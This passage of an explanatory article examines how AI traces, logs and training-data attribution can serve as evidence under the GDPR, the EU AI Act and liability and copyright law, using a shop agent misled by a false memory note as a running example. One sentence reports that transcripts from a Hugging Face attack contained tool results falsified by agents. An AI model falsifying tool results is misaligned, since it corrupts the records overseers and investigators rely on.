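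Similar links could help the shop if it shortened its return period, because every note that depended on the old policy would become unsettled. But they would not have prevented the refusal of the opened headphones, because nothing the note depended on had changed since the model wrote it.

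## What can such traces prove when someone must be held to account?

The links that Eywa and Tether store mainly help the people who run a system. People outside it usually need a trace to contest a decision or make a claim, and the law then affects what the trace must show. In the European Union, the most relevant laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data, and the AI Act.

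### A person who was refused

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. These are mainly decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The main issue in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, C-203/22, 2025) was what this information must contain.

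A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had calculated her score, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to an Austrian court, the information it sent her even suggested that she was creditworthy.

That court's expert wanted the company to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the company's answer.

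The Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data in a concise and intelligible form, even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

By this standard, handing over a complete log would fail because it is a detailed description of the steps. A list of influential training records would probably fail too, because it doesn't show how the system used her own data. A company may still need both the log and the list to prepare its explanation. A readable justification that a model writes afterwards would also fail if the system had actually applied a different principle.

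The bank that decides by nearest neighbours could easily tell its applicant that he would have got the £10,000 loan with two missed payments instead of four, which is the kind of information the Court suggested. But a list of the five past borrowers would expose their finances. When a company thinks an explanation would reveal other people's data or trade secrets, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the case, adds that national law may not set a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

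This kind of answer would mislead the customer who was refused a refund for the headphones. "You would have received a refund if the box had been unopened" is true, but she would conclude that the shop's policy excludes opened products and would see no reason to complain. She needs to know that the agent applied a rule from a stored note, and that the policy contains no such rule. The phrase "principles actually applied" arguably covers the note. It is less clear that the GDPR right covers a refused refund, since she would have to show that the refusal had legal or similarly significant effects.

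### A second right, and an uncertain start date

The AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right also covers decisions that a human makes based on a system's output. But it applies only where no other EU law already provides it, and only to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include those used for credit scoring and recruitment but not for ordinary refunds. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that these restrictions may limit the right's practical effect.

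It is uncertain whether anyone can use the right yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) from the Sozialministerium, Austria's social affairs ministry, gave that date for Article 86. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I.

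Article 86 was not postponed, so on its face it already applies. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk were postponed, so a company could argue that Article 86 has no systems to cover until December 2027. The amended Article 111 supports that argument. Under it, the Act will cover high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules begin only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A claimant could reply that the legislators chose which chapters to postpone and did not choose this one. Until a court settles the point, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

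### An auditor with the logs

An auditor may be less interested in one refusal than in whether the company could have noticed a pattern of wrong ones. *Article 12* (European Commission text) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. *Article 19* (activeMind.legal copy) requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. *Article 26* (European Commission text) puts the same duty on deployers, who must also tell people that they are subject to such a system. These duties have all been postponed, and for Annex III systems they begin in December 2027.

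The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. These must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the log must cover events relevant to risk and monitoring, but Article 12 does not mention prompts, retrieved memories or model versions. A company could perhaps comply with a log that shows only when each request arrived and how it ended. An auditor could use such a log to count refusals, but not to find the headphones note or rerun a decision with the note removed.

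Six months may also be too short for a customer who learns a year later that others received refunds. Even a suitable retention policy doesn't prove that the logs exist. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

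### Who wrote the log, and who could change it?

A company under investigation usually controls the log that might incriminate it. In their survey of agent tracing, Wang and colleagues therefore also record how a trace's records were produced and how well they are protected against modification. A log that software writes as each retrieval happens is better evidence than a model's later account of which memories it used. Even automatic records need care, since the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack included tool results that agents had falsified.

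A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. In a common design, the software computes a short code for each entry $e_k$ from that entry and the code before it:

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1}, e_k)$$

Nobody can feasibly find two inputs for which the function $H$ gives the same code. If the shop later deletes the false note from the entry for the refusal, that entry's code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. The shop could recompute the whole chain, so it has to deposit some of the codes with an outsider as it goes along. These codes can show that an entry hasn't changed since the deposit, but not that it was true or complete when the software wrote it.

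Wang and colleagues found few reports of tamper-evident traces, or of attested traces, whose origin can be confirmed by something other than the log itself. They selected the 71 works in their survey by following citations from 15 starting points, and no second person independently checked their classifications. They warn that a method missing from their tables may still exist. Still, these works are about making agents traceable, so the lack of protection against tampering is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the traces as evidence.

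### One customer's data as another's evidence

Logs contain personal data, and the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. The AI Act's six-month retention rules don't apply where data protection law provides otherwise. This doesn't resolve the conflict, because the data one person wants erased may be evidence that someone else needs.

Suppose the man who returned his headphones after forty-five days asks the shop to delete his conversation. If the shop deletes it but keeps the note, the refusals will continue, and the next customer will find it much harder to show that the rule came from a late return. The GDPR lets the shop keep data needed for legal claims, but the shop may not know that anyone has a claim. It could delete the note together with the conversation, provided it had stored a link between them. It could also keep a short record of only the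 product, the number of days and the outcome, without the man's identity.

Erasure is harder for training records. Deleting a conversation from the training files doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, and it removes evidence an investigator might need to explain the model's behaviour.

### A court deciding who is liable

Courts commonly begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, which is known as the "but for" test. In many civil courts, the claimant must show that it probably would not have. This resembles the dependence test, except that it concerns the conduct of a person or company, while an attribution method scores records.

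The evidence that the headphones note caused the refusal would be strong. In the reruns, the note raised the refusal rate from 4% to 94%. If it never turns a refusal into a refund, about 96% of the refusals that occur with it would not have occurred without it ($0.90 / 0.94$). But a customer suing the shop would also have to connect the note to something the shop did or failed to do, for example by showing that the agent would have granted the refund if the shop had made it open the policy before every refusal. Reruns with that requirement in place could test this directly.

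The "but for" test works much less well for training records. Suppose a model refuses a certain request in 80% of runs, and a million training records each raise the log-probability of the refusal by 0.000002. Removing one record lowers the refusal rate to 79.99984%. If the effects simply add up, removing all of them lowers it to about 11%. The records together are therefore very probably a "but for" cause of a refusal, even though no single record is.

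Suppose one company supplied half of these records and two others supplied a quarter each. By the same reasoning as for the note, about 63% of the refusals would not have happened without the first company's records. The figure for each of the smaller suppliers is 39%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. A court that required more than 50% would treat only the first company's data as a cause, although the other two together supplied just as much. This calculation also assumes perfect scores, but actual estimates for pretraining data are far too rough to show whether a supplier is above or below 50%.

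Many legal systems relax the but-for test when two causes were each enough to produce the harm, as in Halpern and Pearl's example of two arsonists. That exception does not obviously help when there are a million causes, each far too weak to produce the harm alone.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that when a system keeps adapting as people use it, nobody may be able to establish whether a discriminatory pattern came from its training data or from its use. The organisation could then profit from the system and escape liability for the harm. The argument seems too pessimistic about memory records, which an investigator with a good log can test, but more convincing for training data.

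Lawmakers can make liability depend less on such tracing. *Fluid Agency* describes the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability for defective products and treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. Under strict liability, a claimant needn't prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must still connect the defect to the harm. She might be able to present the model's behaviour as the defect without finding the training records that produced it.

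Even when nobody disputes how the harm came about, a court may have to divide the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, includes the case of a novelist whose publisher advises him to share his manuscript through view-only links. He forgets and emails the file to some friends. One of them uploads it to an AI system for feedback, and the company that runs the system trains on uploads unless users opt out. The system's next version reproduces key excerpts, and the novelist loses a $100,000 book deal.

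The leak would not have happened without the actions of each of the three parties, the novelist, the friend and the company, so all three meet the "but for" test. The jurors therefore have to judge what each should have done. The company could have asked for explicit consent before training on uploads, and the friend could have opted out or written the feedback himself. A training record can prove that the company used the file, but it can't show how much of the loss the company ought to bear.

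### An author who wants credit or payment

Authors may rely on different kinds of connection between their work and a model. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes similarity between the output and the work, causal influence of the work on the model, and a developer's use of the work. It notes that similarity doesn't show that the model relied on the work.

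The document that matches a model's output word for word, the one that most influenced it and the one that supports its claim can be three different documents. Suppose a model writes about a shipwreck, "The lifeboat reached her at dawn after four hours of rowing." A text search finds the same sentence on a tourist website. An influence method gives its highest score to a novel full of rescues at sea. Only the harbour master's report, which records when the boat left and arrived, is good evidence that the rowing took four hours.

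The website's owner might have a copyright claim, unless the owner took the sentence from somebody else. The novelist would need a law or contract that requires payment for influence. A reader who wants to check what the sentence says needs the harbour master's report, regardless of who is paid. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents an attribution method, warns that scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation.

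According to *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026), existing copyright law can apply both when a developer trains on a protected work and when an output is substantially similar to one. The paper proposes a further criterion: whether the model could still have produced the output without the work in its training data. If comparable outputs consistently fail to appear without the work, that is evidence that the work was necessary.

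This is close to a "but for" test for authors, and it has the same problem with redundancy as removing the kettle's documents one at a time. If a model could learn the same unusual plot from either of two novels, neither novelist meets the criterion. Testing the novels together might be fairer, but someone would then have to decide which works belong in the group.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) suggests a simpler rule for deciding who pays after a model copies a work. The provider would pay if the work appeared too often in the training data, and experts for each side could examine the data and testify. Counting copies is much easier than estimating influence, although the parties could still argue about what counts as a copy and how many are too many.

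Regular payments require more than a yes or no. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), a study of payments for AI-generated music, observes that two attribution methods can rank musicians in a similar order but give them scores that differ by orders of magnitude. With invented scores, a platform that divides £1,000 in proportion to influence might pay:

| Musician | Score, first method | Payment | Score, second method | Payment |
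|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | £500 | 1,000 | £989 |
| B | 3 | £300 | 10 | £10 |
| C | 2 | £200 | 1 | £1 |

The two methods agree on the order, which might satisfy a developer choosing training data, but Musician C would have good reason to object to the second method. *What's a Credit Worth?* proposes scoring each musician's whole catalogue instead of single songs, which suits payment because a catalogue usually has one payee. It also accounts for noise in the scores when setting payments. But it finds current audio attribution too noisy to track the contributions of musicians with highly identifiable styles, who would benefit from royalties.

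### What outsiders can find out

An author can't test any of this without information from the developer. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) points out that people who supply data often have to assess its value from outside, so what they can learn depends largely on how much the developer discloses about the model and its training.

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. It names a few large sources, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the part of the form for the most relevant domain names that crawlers visited, it gives types of site, such as technical documentation, and top-level domains "such as .com, .org,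 and .net". It also lists "acquired physical texts" as a source of some of the data.

A novelist could learn from this that the developer probably used printed books, but not whether hers was among them. She could search an OLMo model's published training data in seconds, but she would need the developer's cooperation or a court order to search Claude's. She might have to sue before knowing whether she had grounds.

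### Repair and blame

Consumer groups have a good case for demanding explanations despite these difficulties. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge an unfair or wrong decision if they don't know why it was made. The Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) notes that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. A trace can also help people who never complain. Once the shop has found the false note, it can search its logs for every refusal in which the agent received that note and offer those customers refunds.

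But a trace through source records can make a decision look like an accident of the data. The shop could truthfully say that a faulty note caused the refusal, and that a language model wrote the note. It could even use the W3C provenance vocabulary to record the summarising software as an agent with some responsibility for the note. *Fluid Agency* points out that an AI system is not a legal person, so it can't legally be an employee or agent. Somebody at the shop chose to let software turn old conversations into rules, and to let the AI agent refuse refunds without opening the policy. These choices may not appear in any training or memory record.

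Companies can log such choices as well. The IAPP article argues that an organisational chart doesn't prove that anyone oversees a system. An auditor needs to see who the reviewer is, what they have authority to decide, what should prompt them to step in, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For the shop, the log would include who approved the software that writes the notes and whether anyone was supposed to check the notes before the agent used them.
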